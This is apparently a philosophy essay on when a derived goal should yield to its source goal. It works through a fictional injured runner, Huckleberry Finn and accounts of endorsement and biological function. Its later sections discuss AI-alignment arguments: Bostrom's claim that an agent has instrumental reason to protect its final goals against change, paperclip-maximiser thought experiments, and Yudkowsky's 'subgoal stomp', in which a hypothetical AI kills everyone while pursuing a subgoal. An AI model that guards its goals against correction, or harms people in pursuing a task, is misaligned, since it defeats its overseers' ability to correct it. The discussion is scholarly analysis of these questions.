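Ana now knows about the conflict. She may endorse both her concern for health and her running, only one of them, or neither. The table gives each theory's verdict on continuing to train, leaving aside her friendships and her promise to Marta.

| | Endorses both | Endorses only her health | Endorses only her running | Endorses neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Both goals are hers, and she must rank them | Running moves her against her will | She runs of her own free will | Neither desire gives her a reason |
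| Watson | She should do what she judges best overall | She acts against her values | She acts on her values | Running at most relieves a craving |
| Bratman | Her policies must say how much each counts | She fails to govern herself | She governs herself | Neither counts in her deliberation |
| Korsgaard | She must fit her identities together | She has no reason to run | She has a reason to run, within the limits set by valuing humanity | She has no reason to run |
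| Brandt | It depends how strong each desire is after exposure to the facts | Running may still be rational | Running may be irrational | Running may still be rational |

Brandt's verdicts differ from the rest because he tests whether a desire would survive, and someone may endorse a desire that wouldn't. The other four agree on most of the table. They all find fault with Ana's carrying on if she endorses only her health, and they all defend it to some extent if she endorses only her running.

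The column in which she endorses both goals probably describes more people than any other, and endorsement helps these people least. Suppose Ana still intends both to recover and to race, and believes she can't do both. If she firmly endorses both intentions, she is exactly as incoherent as before, and may find it harder to give up either one.

### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps a man called Jim escape slavery. Huck has grown up believing that this is stealing, and he decides to turn Jim in. But when two men looking for runaways ask who is on his raft, he can't bring himself to tell them, and lets them believe there is smallpox on board. Afterwards he thinks he did wrong because he was too weak to do right.

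Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck deserves credit for protecting Jim. While travelling with Jim, Huck has come to see him as a person much like himself. He doesn't turn this into an argument, but he protects Jim because Jim is a person, which is also why handing him over would be wrong. Huck therefore responds to a good moral reason while believing he is acting badly, and he would have done worse by following the principle he accepted.

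On the raft, Huck goes against a decision he has made, so both Frankfurt and Watson would seem to count his action as less than fully his own. Later in the book he writes a letter giving Jim away, then tears it up and accepts that he will go to hell. By then, on Frankfurt's account, he may well identify with his wish to help, because a second-order volition doesn't have to express a moral judgement. For Watson, whether tearing up the letter is fully Huck's own act depends on whether he values returning slaves to their owners. Watson distinguishes values from attitudes merely absorbed, such as a horror of divorce that persists in a man who sees no reason to stay married. But Huck seems to believe what he learned, and if so he still acts against his values when he tears up the letter. On either theory, knowing what Huck endorses doesn't tell us what he should do.

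Another of Arpaly's cases is closer to Ana's. Emily has always believed that she should get a doctorate in chemistry. Lately she has felt restless and unhappy, and she leaves the programme while thinking it irrational to do so. But she feels this way because of good evidence that the programme doesn't suit her, which she hasn't considered in deliberating. Arpaly concludes that Emily acts more rationally by leaving than she would by staying. Suppose Ana endorses her marathon plan but keeps finding excuses to skip sessions because her shin frightens her. She may call herself lazy, even though skipping sessions is a better response to the fracture than following the plan she endorses.

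Huck's sympathy, which was wiser than his judgement, came from what he had learned about Jim. Ana would feel like running whether or not her bone had healed, so her urge is no evidence about the bone. She therefore can't use Huck's case to argue that her urge to run is wiser than her judgement that she ought to rest.

Agolli discusses Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's view that people can't normally learn to ignore only the misleading warnings, because they would have to be sensitive to mistakes they had failed to notice. Ana has no such sensitivity to mistakes about her shin, so she should go by the scans.

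### Endorsement that someone else produced

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele imagines two philosophers. Ann works all day because she values nothing more than her work, while Beth is easy-going and has other interests. Their dean wants more publications, so he has Beth brainwashed overnight to give her Ann's values. Beth wakes up wanting above all to work, and when she reflects on this desire, she wholeheartedly approves of it.

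If only the present structure of Beth's will matters, her devotion to work is as much her own as Ann's is. Frankfurt accepts this sort of result. He thinks we become responsible for our characters by identifying with our attitudes now, whatever caused them, and he rejects Aristotle's view that we must have helped to produce them. In his 1971 article, he imagined that someone had deliberately made the willing addict an addict. He thinks that person and the addict may both be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug, just as two people who each flick a switch for the same light at the same moment may each be fully responsible for its going on.

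Many people find this hard to believe about Beth. But even if Frankfurt is right about responsibility, Beth may have good reason to drop her new goal. Suppose Ana's coach gets a bonus for every runner who finishes the marathon, and has spent four years praising those who run through pain and mocking those who rest. Ana now proudly endorses running on injuries. The goal may be hers, and we may hold her responsible for pursuing it, but neither makes it good for her. *Desires... and Beliefs... of One's Own* similarly argues that an account of autonomous action should focus on whether the agent has reason to have her desires and act on them, rather than on which desires are her own.

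Ana could try to protect herself by learning how the coach is paid and then reflecting again. If she gets angry and loses interest in running through pain, the reflection has worked. But the coach may also have shaped the standards she uses when she reflects, so that she hears about the bonus and thinks, "He deserves it for making me tough." Her desire would then pass Brandt's test, fit her policies and suit her identity as a runner. None of these tests can reliably detect manipulation that has changed her standards as well as her desires.

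This doesn't mean Ana should distrust everything other people taught her to value. Ruth the shopkeeper may have learned honesty from a strict father, and her honesty is still worth having. To judge the coach's influence, Ana has to look at how running on injuries helps and harms her, ideally with help from someone he hasn't trained.

People can also mislead themselves without a coach's help. Ana may say that she stands by her running because she loves it, when she is mostly afraid of getting old. Watson observes that some desires make us think their objects worthwhile only while we have the desire. Not everything we enjoy because of an appetite is like this, since someone who has just eaten can still think that good meals are an important part of life. So Ana could ask herself about the marathon when she has no desire to run, such as after a long supper. If the training seems worthwhile only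 when she wants to run, she should doubt that she really values it.

### After Ana has made up her mind

Suppose Ana passes all these checks. She knows what the scans mean, nobody has manipulated her, and when she reflects calmly she still thinks racing this autumn is worth more to her than a full recovery. She gives up her intention to recover fully and keeps training.

Now that she endorses the running, she is no longer incoherent. It is her own goal, and if she stopped she would be giving up something she values. It would therefore be a mistake to say that something in her is working against her, as we could if she hated running and carried on anyway, like the unwilling addict. Her friends might reasonably stop treating her as someone who can't help herself, and instead argue with her about whether she is right.

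But endorsing her running doesn't change her bones. Training still harms them, and she couldn't have both the race and a full recovery even if she changed her mind and wanted both. Her endorsement also doesn't make her running more valuable. She has already counted her love of running as worth 20, and she can't add another 20 for approving of that love on reflection.

Whether Ana is responding well to her reasons depends on whether the figure of 20 is right. On a desire-based theory, it may be right just because of how much she wants to run. On a value-based theory, she could be fully sincere and clear-headed and still be giving up too much for a race.

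## When the source goal should be revised instead

Ana has so far valued good health at 100 without asking what she means by it. Suppose she means having the densest bones possible. On reflection, she may decide that this isn't worth giving up her running group for, and that she was wrong to want it so much. The conflict would then count against her source goal as well as her training. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can reach such a conclusion by reasoning.

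### What Hume allows

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume held that we can use reason to learn what is true and what causes what, but that reason can move us to act only by serving something we already want. He wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. For him, a desire is unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it rests on a false belief about its object or about how to get it.

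Allport's cases suggest that Hume was too optimistic in expecting such desires to disappear along with the mistake. In his view, a man who wants a fruit for its taste stops wanting it once someone convinces him that it tastes bad. Similarly, Hume calls our willing of a means "only secondary" and says we become indifferent to the means once we discover it won't bring about the end.

On the Humean view, reason judges only means, but Ana can still revise her idea of health. If she wants to be healthy so that she can see her children grow up, health is itself a means, and she may learn that having the densest possible bones wouldn't help. She can also find that she wants other things more. Bernard Williams, who developed Hume's approach in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), adds that deliberating includes working out what would satisfy a vague desire, such as one for an entertaining evening,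 and imagining an outcome vividly, which can create or destroy a desire. On this view, Ana can't discover that something she wants for its own sake isn't worth wanting unless something else she wants, or would come to want by deliberating, counts against it.

*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) sets out an argument for this limit, which Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. We can learn an instrumental goal by checking it against some further goal. But if Ana changes a final goal for a reason, the old goal must have failed some standard of hers, and that standard seems to have been her real final goal all along. If she changes it for no reason, the change is arbitrary and she has learned nothing. So it seems impossible to learn a final goal.

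### Dewey and the price of roast pork

John Dewey thought that we can't judge an end properly without considering what pursuing it involves. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he discusses a comic story by Charles Lamb in which people first taste roast pork after a house burns down with pigs inside. They like it so much that they keep building houses, shutting pigs inside and burning the houses down. Dewey says that if the value of ends didn't depend on the means, there would be nothing absurd about this.

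Dewey holds that we start evaluating when something is wrong, and that an "end-in-view" is a proposal for putting it right. We test the proposal by acting on it, as we test a hypothesis. Suppose Ana was always tired and got out of breath on the stairs, so she made health her goal and took up running. If looking after her bones then meant giving up so much activity that she was tired and breathless again, she would have reason to revise the goal of health, because it would no longer solve the problem she adopted it to solve.

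A Humean can reply that the pork-eaters also want houses, so they only need to weigh one desire against another. This explains why they should stop. Dewey answers that we can appraise the desire for a house in the same way, by looking at what it takes to satisfy it and what follows if we do, and that no end is permanently exempt from this. Dewey's view better describes how people's ends change over a lifetime, but it gives Ana little help in deciding when she has examined her ends enough.

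### Saying what health includes

Henry Richardson offers a more definite method in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). Many of our ends are vague, and he thinks we can often resolve a conflict by making one of them more specific instead of weighing them against each other. He calls this specification, and had defined it for moral norms in a 1990 article. Under that definition, anything that satisfies the specific norm must also satisfy the original. The specific norm must add substantive detail, such as when, how or for whom to act, and each addition must be relevant to the original.

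Ana's original goal was to be healthy. After the scans, she began to take this to mean having the densest bones possible. Suppose a specialist tells her that the best way to get them is to give up running for good and lift weights at home. Before accepting this advice, she can ask whether having the densest bones possible is what she meant by being healthy. She has an uncle with excellent bones who has no energy and sees nobody, and she has never thought of him as healthy. The World Health Organization's 1946 constitution also includes social well-being in its definition of health, so it isn't odd for her to count company as part of being healthy.

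She therefore goes back to "being healthy" and specifies it differently, as having bones sound enough for an active old age, vigour for ordinary days, and regular company. She can then compare her plans:

| Plan | Sound bones | Vigour | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at home | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weights at home and Thursday suppers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three short runs a week with the group, once her shin heals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
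| Full marathon training | No | For now | Yes |

Two plans satisfy the new goal. Her love of running is a reason to choose the short runs, but she still has to allow for her tendency to slide back into full training. If company is now part of health, she also has to subtract it from the 40 she gave her friendships.

The method can't justify running the marathon. Running on a fracture isn't healthy on the original understanding, so no specification of health can permit it. If Ana drops bones from the list altogether, she has replaced her end rather than clarified it. Richardson allows that, but Ana would have to defend the change by showing how it fits her other ends.

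Ana also doesn't have to make everything she does in a week serve the new end. Tenenbaum, in *Rational Powers in Action III*, calls baking a cake a "gappy" action because not everything the baker does between starting and finishing is a means to the cake. Ana can likewise be pursuing health in a month with several late nights.

Petersen thinks specification offers a way out of Hume's dilemma. Ana changes her end to make her goals and beliefs fit together better, and he argues that overall coherence is substantial enough to guide her reasoning but too formal to be a further goal. A Humean could reply that she has only found out what satisfies a vague desire she had from the start. A Humean could also say that Ebenezer Scrooge, who comes to value warmth over money, always wanted to be happy and only learned a better means. Petersen objects that a goal as vague as happiness gives almost no guidance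 until someone has said what it includes. He concludes that there is no sharp line between specifying an end and finding the means to a vaguer one. If he is right, the two sides disagree more about how to describe Ana's change than about whether she may make it.

### Learning what is worth wanting

Ana could also live with her new end for a while and see how it goes. In *Practical Induction* (1997), Elijah Millgram argues that we learn from experience what is worth wanting, much as we learn from observation what is true. Pleasure, interest and boredom are evidence of what is worth wanting. Someone who tries several committee jobs and finds each one deadening can reasonably conclude that such work isn't worth her while, even if she used to want it for its own sake.

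He argues in part that we often face circumstances we know little about. An agent with a fixed list of ends might become very good at achieving them but have no way to notice that something new mattered. For example, Ana might think of retirement only as a time to avoid breaking her hip, then discover that she enjoys looking after a grandchild.

This differs from Brandt's test, in which a person confronts the facts about what she wants, because Millgram's agent learns by doing things. If Ana spends six weeks protecting her bones and feels nothing when her results improve, but is delighted to walk uphill with her children without pain, she has some evidence about which part of health matters.

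But the evidence is lopsided, because Ana feels the pleasure of a run the same morning, whereas the harm to her bones may not trouble her for twenty years. Tom the miser's experience is also pleasant, partly because he has stopped trying anything else. So Ana should give weight to what older people with brittle bones tell her about their lives, not only to what she has felt herself.

### No goal with a fixed priority

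The method John Rawls named "reflective equilibrium" can take all this evidence into account. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he describes moving back and forth between general principles and considered judgements about particular cases, revising either when they conflict, until they fit. Considered judgements are those we make in good conditions, such as when we aren't frightened and don't stand to gain from the answer. Rawls applied the method to justice, but we can also apply it to a person's ends.

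Ana might start with the principle that health comes before everything else. But she also thinks her sister was right to donate a kidney, and that it would be sad to refuse every skiing holiday for fear of a fall. These judgements conflict with the principle, so she might weaken it to say that health comes before any single race. The weaker principle fits her other judgements and still counts against the marathon.

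On this method, Ana's source goal has no special authority just because it came first. It will often survive anyway, because many of her other ends depend on it. She needs her health for her work, her walks with her children and running itself, while little besides the race depends on marathon training. For the same reason, we can usually expect an agent to give up a derived goal when it conflicts with a source goal.

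Brandt complained that the method may only reshuffle our prejudices. A thoroughly selfish man could bring his principles and judgements into perfect agreement. This objection is serious if agreement is all the method requires, but weaker if some starting points have independent support, as when the scans support Ana's belief about her bones.

### How to tell a revision from an excuse

Someone who has already decided to run could use any of these methods to rationalise that decision. Ana might say that health includes vigour, and that she will carry on because nothing makes her feel more vigorous than marathon training.

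She can check whether she thought of health this way before it was convenient. If she has pitied her uncle for years, she did not invent her view about company after seeing the scans. She can also write down what she thinks health includes before working out which plans it allows, or ask whether she would give the same account to a friend who hated running.

Another good sign is that the new end rules out something she wants. Her specification ruled out the marathon, whereas an excuse would probably have allowed it. And if she really wants company, she should be pleased to get it at the Thursday suppers. Finally, a change in what she wants shouldn't change how she reads the scans.

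None of these checks is conclusive, because people can have mixed motives. Ana might also arrive at a sensible idea of health through wishful thinking. We could then criticise how she came to accept it, as Way's basing principles allow, without asking her to give it up.

### The case for protecting final goals

Suppose Ana goes further and stops caring about her health. Giving up a goal is one of the three ways to resolve the incoherence, but it may seem self-defeating because it makes her much less likely to be healthy. Writers on artificial intelligence have developed this thought into a general argument.

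Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them, whatever they are. He calls this "goal-content integrity". Stephen Omohundro had earlier proposed that advanced AI systems would have certain basic drives, tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

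Bostrom restricts the argument to final goals and says an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more. The argument therefore doesn't apply to Ana's goal of being healthy if she wants to be healthy only to see her children grow up.

Bostrom also describes cases in which an agent might change its final goals. It might adopt keeping its word as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. It might change a goal because others prefer it to have a different one, or because it already wants to become, say, a more compassionate agent. It might delete part of a goal that takes up a lot of memory and will hardly ever matter. Humans often let their final goals drift, and Bostrom suggests that this may be because we don't know precisely what those goals are.

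Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that such arguments need an account of what promoting a goal means. We met this problem when measuring how much Ana's training affects her health. If she wants her village clinic to stay open, and the council has already funded it for the next thirty years, then whether she keeps wanting this makes almost no difference to whether the clinic stays open.

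### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons). Bostrom's argument concerns only means-rationality. They argue that abandoning a goal doesn't make an agent fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

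In one example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. Nobody offers her any on Monday, and that night she abandons the goal. On Tuesday she turns down a slice, but she no longer has the goal, so refusing isn't a failure to pursue it. She doesn't seem to be means-irrational at any time.

The obvious reply is that she was irrational on Monday night. She still wanted to eat Tuesday's cake and could see that she would eat it only if she kept her goal, so keeping the goal was a necessary means. If she had thrown away her only train ticket to a party with cake on Tuesday, we would criticise her as soon as she did it.

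Southan, Ward and Semler answer that goals are a special kind of means. Throwing away the ticket would leave Ronya with a goal she couldn't achieve, but abandoning the goal would leave her with nothing to fail at. Their critics respond that means-irrationality consists in not taking the means, whether or not the agent later fails by her own standards.

The dispute partly depends on how the agent loses the goal. If Ana reconsiders and stops wanting to recover, there may be no moment when she both intends to recover and refuses the means, so the timing argument seems right about this case. But suppose she firmly intends to be healthy next year, and tonight takes a pill that she knows will make her stop caring by morning. Here the critics seem right, because she still has the goal when she swallows the pill and is knowingly undermining it.

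Another reply is that a goal-directed agent judges the future by the goals it has now. Let $V_0$ be its present way of valuing outcomes, $V_t$ the way it will value them at time $t$, and $s_t$ the state of the world at that time. It could try to maximise either of these:

$$\text{Present goals:}\ \sum_t V_0(s_t) \qquad\qquad \text{Goals at the time:}\ \sum_t V_t(s_t)$$

Suppose a machine makes 10 paperclips a day for 10 days, but after the first day it could switch its goal to counting specks of dust, at 1,000 a day. If it judges both options by its present goal, keeping that goal is worth 100 paperclips and switching is worth 10. If it judges each day by that day's goal, and a speck counts as much as a paperclip, switching is worth 10 + 9 × 1,000 = 9,010. An agent that judges the first way will protect its goals, while one that judges the second way will look for goals that are easy to satisfy.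 Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved results along these lines in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016).

The timing argument is compatible with this. Its conclusion is only that abandoning a goal is not irrational, and a particular machine might still not do it. If engineers build a machine that judges the future by its present goals, we should expect it to keep those goals.

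Some irrationality may also show up only over time. Petersen discusses Sharon Street's character Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays but minds it as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. To save a little on the anaesthetic, she books a painful operation for a Tuesday, knowing that on the day she will be horrified and cancel unless she hires thugs to drag her there. Street describes her as a person at war with herself, and Petersen thinks her practical reasoning is clearly incoherent. Ana, by contrast, changes her mind once, because of something she has learned, and won't reverse the change a week later.

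Even if Ana can give up her health without being irrational about means, she may be making a terrible mistake about what is worth having. The timing argument does not rebut that criticism, because it concerns means, not the choice of ends.

### Whether a very intelligent agent would change its goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think this is true only if intelligence means skill at achieving given goals. Humans have a more general intelligence, which includes reflecting on goals, often because two of them conflict. If someone had brought you up to count grains of sand, you could ask whether it was worth doing and stop. Müller and Cannon consider four things that might prevent a generally superintelligent agent from doing the same, and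 think all four conflict with the fact that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, takes the possibilities one at a time:

| Possibility | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| It can't reflect on its goals | False, since a superintelligent agent can do whatever thinking humans can |
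| It can but wouldn't | It would sometimes, though how often is unclear and may depend on its design |
| It would reflect but never revise them | Close to the truth, apart from special cases |
| It would revise them but not act on the new ones | False, since an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve |

He defends the third answer with a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If something prompts it to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it can judge "better" only by the number of paperclips. Switching would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. It would switch for the sake of paperclips, though, if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy it and every paperclip in reach unless it took up ecosystem preservation, and offered to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did.

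The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more and give up paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its original goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal, not simply making paperclips.

This is Hume's dilemma again. If we redescribe the original goal whenever an agent changes it for a reason, then it is true by definition that no agent can revise a final goal for a reason. We also can't say what an agent's final goal was until we see whether the agent changes, so the argument can't help us predict whether a machine that has made paperclips for years will continue.

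Dung gives a better reply to Müller and Cannon in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*. He argues that being able to revise a goal doesn't give an agent a motive to do so. A machine could write excellent papers on ethics without caring about their conclusions. Humans do revise their goals, but Dung suggests that our truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. He adds that in many current AI systems, processes independent of the system's own reasoning may determine its final goals, and that this might not be true of humans.

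The comparison with breathing doesn't fit Ana very well. People do fast, and some go on hunger strike, because they care about something else more. Nothing Ana wants seems as isolated from her other goals as paperclips are from the machine's, so she can nearly always question one goal in light of another.

### Goals that an agent has to learn

Petersen argues that a machine with a complicated goal would be in a similar position, because nobody could program in every detail of the goal beforehand. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether to count staples, clips too small to hold paper, or clips in a world with no paper left. The machine would have to learn the answers, and Petersen thinks that learning what one's final goal is amounts to reasoning about it.

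He illustrates this with a design that Bostrom favours, based on work by the AI researcher Daniel Dewey. The machine considers many candidate utility functions $U_i$, estimates how likely each one is to be the right one, and takes the average:

$$U(w) = \sum_i P(U_i \text{ is right} \mid w)\,U_i(w)$$

Suppose a machine has two candidates for what it should value. Under the first, a paperclip counts only if someone could use it, so a world with people and a modest supply of clips scores 1, and a lifeless world full of tiny clips scores 0. Under the second, only the shape counts, so the scores are 0.1 and 1. If the machine gives the first candidate a probability of 0.8, the world with people is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the lifeless one is worth 0.2. If that probability falls to 0.1, the values become 0.19 and 0.9. The machine now pursues the lifeless world because its beliefs about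 what it should value have changed.

Some standard still has to determine which candidate is right, and a Humean will say that this standard is the machine's real final goal. Petersen admits that the design pushes much of the problem back a step, because nobody knows how to specify the standard. He also hopes that coherent reasoning will lead such a machine towards ethical behaviour, which is much harder to establish. Gibbard objected to Korsgaard that a perfectly coherent Caligula might aim to maximise suffering. The argument also wouldn't apply to a machine whose goal is simple enough to program in full.

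The argument about learning is more convincing when we apply it to people. When Ana decided four years ago to be healthy, she had no view about how much bone density an evening with her friends was worth, because she had never had to choose between them. She has to form one now, and she can't use Bostrom's argument to decide which answer would preserve her original goal, because that goal didn't include an answer.

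## When the source goal belongs to evolution or a designer

Ana chose to run for the sake of her health, so when she learned that running was damaging it, she lost one of her own reasons to run. Other goals serve a purpose that the person pursuing them never had. Natural selection gave people desires that helped their ancestors leave descendants, and parents, managers and engineers give others goals for purposes they may not disclose. Someone who discovers that such a goal no longer serves its original purpose may not have lost any reason to pursue it.

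### What a trait is for

Biologists say what a trait is for without assuming that anyone intended it for that purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, for example, gives secreting melatonin as a function of the brain's pineal gland.

Ruth Millikan gave a general account of such functions in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Roughly, a thing has the proper function of doing something if it is a copy of earlier things that did it, and it exists partly because they did it. Your heart is a copy, by way of your genes, of your ancestors' hearts. Those hearts pumped blood, which kept your ancestors alive long enough to have children, so the pumping helps explain why you have a heart. The hearts also made a thumping sound, but the sound didn't help anyone survive, so making it isn't a function of your heart.

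Neander holds that a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it, which gives the same answer about hearts. Millikan's account also covers things that are not copies. A chameleon sitting among leaves may turn a pattern of browns that no chameleon has shown before. The mechanism that produced the pattern has the function of matching the animal's skin to its surroundings, so the new pattern's function is to match those leaves.

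On both views, a thing's function depends on its history, not on what it does now. Hardly any sperm fertilise an egg, but that is still what sperm are for. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, which is why we can say it has malfunctioned. Bauer (2007) notes in *Normativity without Artifice* that describing a function as a job allows that a thing may do its job more or less well. Philosophers have used this idea to explain how a mind can make mistakes. Teleosemantic theories, which Kingsbury sets out and defends in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, explain what a mental state is about in terms of proper functions, so a false belief can be a kind of failure to do a job.

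### Malfunction without irrationality

A desire can work as selection shaped it to and still be a bad guide, like the elation that kept Ana going despite a cracked shin. Suppose natural selection favoured violent jealousy in men because it drove rivals away. When a jealous man hits his wife's colleague, his jealousy is doing what selection favoured it for. Another man may never feel the urge to hit anyone because a gene disrupts the mechanism. By the standard of function, the second man is the one with a malfunction, but he isn't irrational and has no reason to become violent.

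Knowing what a desire is for doesn't tell us whether to act on it. It may help us predict what will happen if we do, since a desire that helped our ancestors find food or avoid snakes will often help us do the same. But then our reason to act on it is that we want food and don't want snakebites.

### The contraception case

Nadia and her husband enjoy sex and don't want children. Nadia reads that natural selection favoured sexual desire because it led to offspring. Her contraceptive pill therefore prevents the effect that explains why she has the desire. Does she now have a reason to stop taking the pill?

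In a passage that Econlib (2010) quotes from *The Moral Animal*, Robert Wright explains that natural selection gave people a love of sex and a love for the children who arrived nine months later, so they didn't need an overwhelming conscious desire for children. This worked well until people had contraceptive technology.

*Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay on why people have so many separate desires, imagines a human engineer, instead of evolution, inventing a creature that can reason about consequences. The engineer could give it the single explicit goal of spreading its genes, along with the information that sex and fatty food usually help. Such a creature wouldn't invent condoms, as humans did. An article in the magazine Discover argues from contraception, adoption and vows of celibacy that people are plainly not trying to spread their genes.

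Nadia differs from Ana because she never wanted sex for the sake of having children. If Ana trained only for her health, she had to stop because her belief that training was good for her turned out to be false. Nadia has learned what caused her desire, but that cause was never her reason for acting on it, so the discovery doesn't show that she was wrong about her reasons.

We can check this with the formula for the value of a derived goal. Suppose Nadia values avoiding pregnancy this year at 50. The pill raises her chance of avoiding it from 0.15 to 0.93, and its side effects subtract 4:

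$$50 \times (0.93 - 0.15) - 4 = 35$$

What she read doesn't change any of these numbers. It would matter only if we added leaving descendants to her source goals, and she has no such goal. If she did want to have a child one day, that would count because she wanted it.

Natural selection has no goals, so Nadia isn't thwarting evolution either. Some of her ancestors' relatives had weaker sexual desires and left fewer descendants, so those weaker desires became rarer. That doesn't mean she should have any particular number of children.

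Some people object to contraception because they think sex is for reproduction, but most of them believe God made it so. Their argument relies on a designer who has authority over them and on their wish to obey him. If they came to think that natural selection alone had given sex its reproductive function, the argument would lose its main support.

Learning where a value came from can still matter as evidence. Suppose Nadia has always felt that the suffering of strangers matters much less than that of her relatives. If she learns that natural selection would have given her this feeling whether or not it was correct, she has some reason to doubt it, or at least to look for better support. This is an evolutionary debunking argument, a kind that Dale and Saad consider in connection with artificial intelligence in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. But the argument gives her no reason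 to care more about spreading her genes, and if anything it counts against the values that spread them best.

### Stanovich's rebellion

In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich argues that we should side with people against their genes. He takes his terms from the biologist Richard Dawkins. Genes are "replicators", which pass on their structure by copying, and organisms are "vehicles", which carry the genes and interact with the world. Genes became common if the vehicles they built were good at getting them copied.

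People tend to think that genes exist so that we can reproduce ourselves. Stanovich says this is backwards, because we exist as a result of having been good at copying genes. Nor do children copy us. Each child gets half of a parent's genes, and the share halves again in every generation:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{32}$$

After five generations, a descendant has on average only about 3 per cent of your genes and none of your memories or opinions. So if Nadia thought that she would live on by having children, she would be mistaken.

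Behavior that harms a vehicle can still help spread its genes. A worker honeybee dies after stinging a bear, but her relatives in the hive survive and carry many of the same genes. Unlike the bee, humans can learn about this arrangement and ask whether it suits them. Stanovich thinks they should use what they learn to define their own goals, and he calls people "robots" and "survival machines" to make readers uncomfortable enough to do so.

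One might object that the rebels' ability to reason also evolved, as did many of the desires they would side with when they reason. Nadia's pill lets her satisfy an evolved desire without the result for which selection favoured it, so she hasn't obviously risen above her biology.

This shows that "rebellion" is misleading, but it doesn't damage the argument. Siding with the person doesn't require her to give up every evolved goal. She can keep her love of her friends, her fear of heights and her liking for sweet things as far as they suit the life she wants. She only has to refuse to treat the number of copies of her genes as a reason in itself. Genes don't have interests in the way that Nadia does, since nothing can go well or badly for a molecule, so when "their interests" conflict with hers, only hers count.

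Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, argue in *Adaptationism* (2021) that human rationality should not be measured by the methods mathematicians, economists and philosophers have devised for problems such as doing science and understanding markets. They accept that these methods are useful for such problems, but say that our minds evolved to solve different ones. Someone might be quick to notice when a neighbour is cheating her and still be poor at calculating compound interest. The first ability is the better test of how well natural selection designed her mind.

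But she still has to choose a mortgage. The two sides are mostly answering different questions, one about how well our mental mechanisms do what they evolved to do, and the other about what a person should do given what she wants. According to *Rational distinctions and adaptations* (Over and Evans, 2001), Stanovich and his colleague Richard West themselves separate evolutionary rationality from normative rationality, and think the main function of our slower, more deliberate reasoning has to do with normative rationality. Nadia's question about the pill is also about normative rationality.

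### When the designer is a person

Unlike natural selection, a designer who is a person can sometimes be wronged. Oskar's parents had him because they wanted someone to take over their farm. They brought him up to love animals and get up early, and he does. At twenty he finds their old letters and learns of their plan. By then he wants to be a vet in the city, which would use what they taught him but leave the farm with no one to run it.

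Oskar may have reasons to go home. His parents are getting old, he loves them, and perhaps he once promised to come back. But he would have these reasons even if his parents had never planned anything. They created his love of animals for the sake of the farm, but that doesn't give him another reason to return. If it did, parents could give their children obligations just by having a plan for them.

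Oskar's parents could rightly say that his upbringing has failed by the standard of their own purpose, but it doesn't follow that Oskar has made a mistake.

Engineers who build an artificial agent are in some ways like Oskar's parents. They give the agent goals they expect will serve their own purpose. If it isn't doing what they designed it for, they can say it is malfunctioning. But it may not be failing by its own standard, and whether it is affects what will happen if they point out the problem.

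### Subgoal stomp

Yudkowsky proposes a design for a benevolent AI in which every goal but one gets its desirability from the goals it serves. He lists several ways such a design could fail, including "subgoal stomp", in which a subgoal damages the supergoal it is meant to serve. In our terms, the subgoal is a derived goal and the supergoal is its source goal.

Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that someone asks to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. The AI converts the solar system into computers to work on it, killing everyone. If it took on the problem to help the person who asked, it has defeated its own purpose, because that person is dead. Yudkowsky compares this to putting your shoes on before your socks.

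An AI might do this because it hasn't looked far enough ahead. Yudkowsky suggests giving it simple rules for when to think harder, such as putting much more effort into predicting an action's consequences if the action would affect many grams of matter. He also expects that an AI prone to this sort of mistake would make many small ones first, and that an AI clever enough to take apart the solar system would notice that doing so would kill its user.

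Habit could produce the same kind of failure. Suppose a programmer asks an AI for the time every evening between 6:22 and 6:53. After eight weeks, the AI has learned to begin its answer with "six" without checking. One evening the programmer asks at 7:13, and it answers "six-thirteen". The AI's goal was to give the right time, so it has failed by its own standard, and it would try to correct the habit if it detected the error. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI should record why it adopted each shortcut, so that it can discard the shortcut when the reason no longer holds. Ana might have benefited from a similar record of why she began running.

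The entry *Subgoal Stomp* describes a more drastic version, in which a fault makes the subgoal replace the supergoal. This resembles Allport's functional autonomy, except that the cause is a bug rather than years of practice. The change is a failure by the standard of the goals the agent had when it happened, but afterwards the agent has a new supergoal and may pursue it without any conflict.

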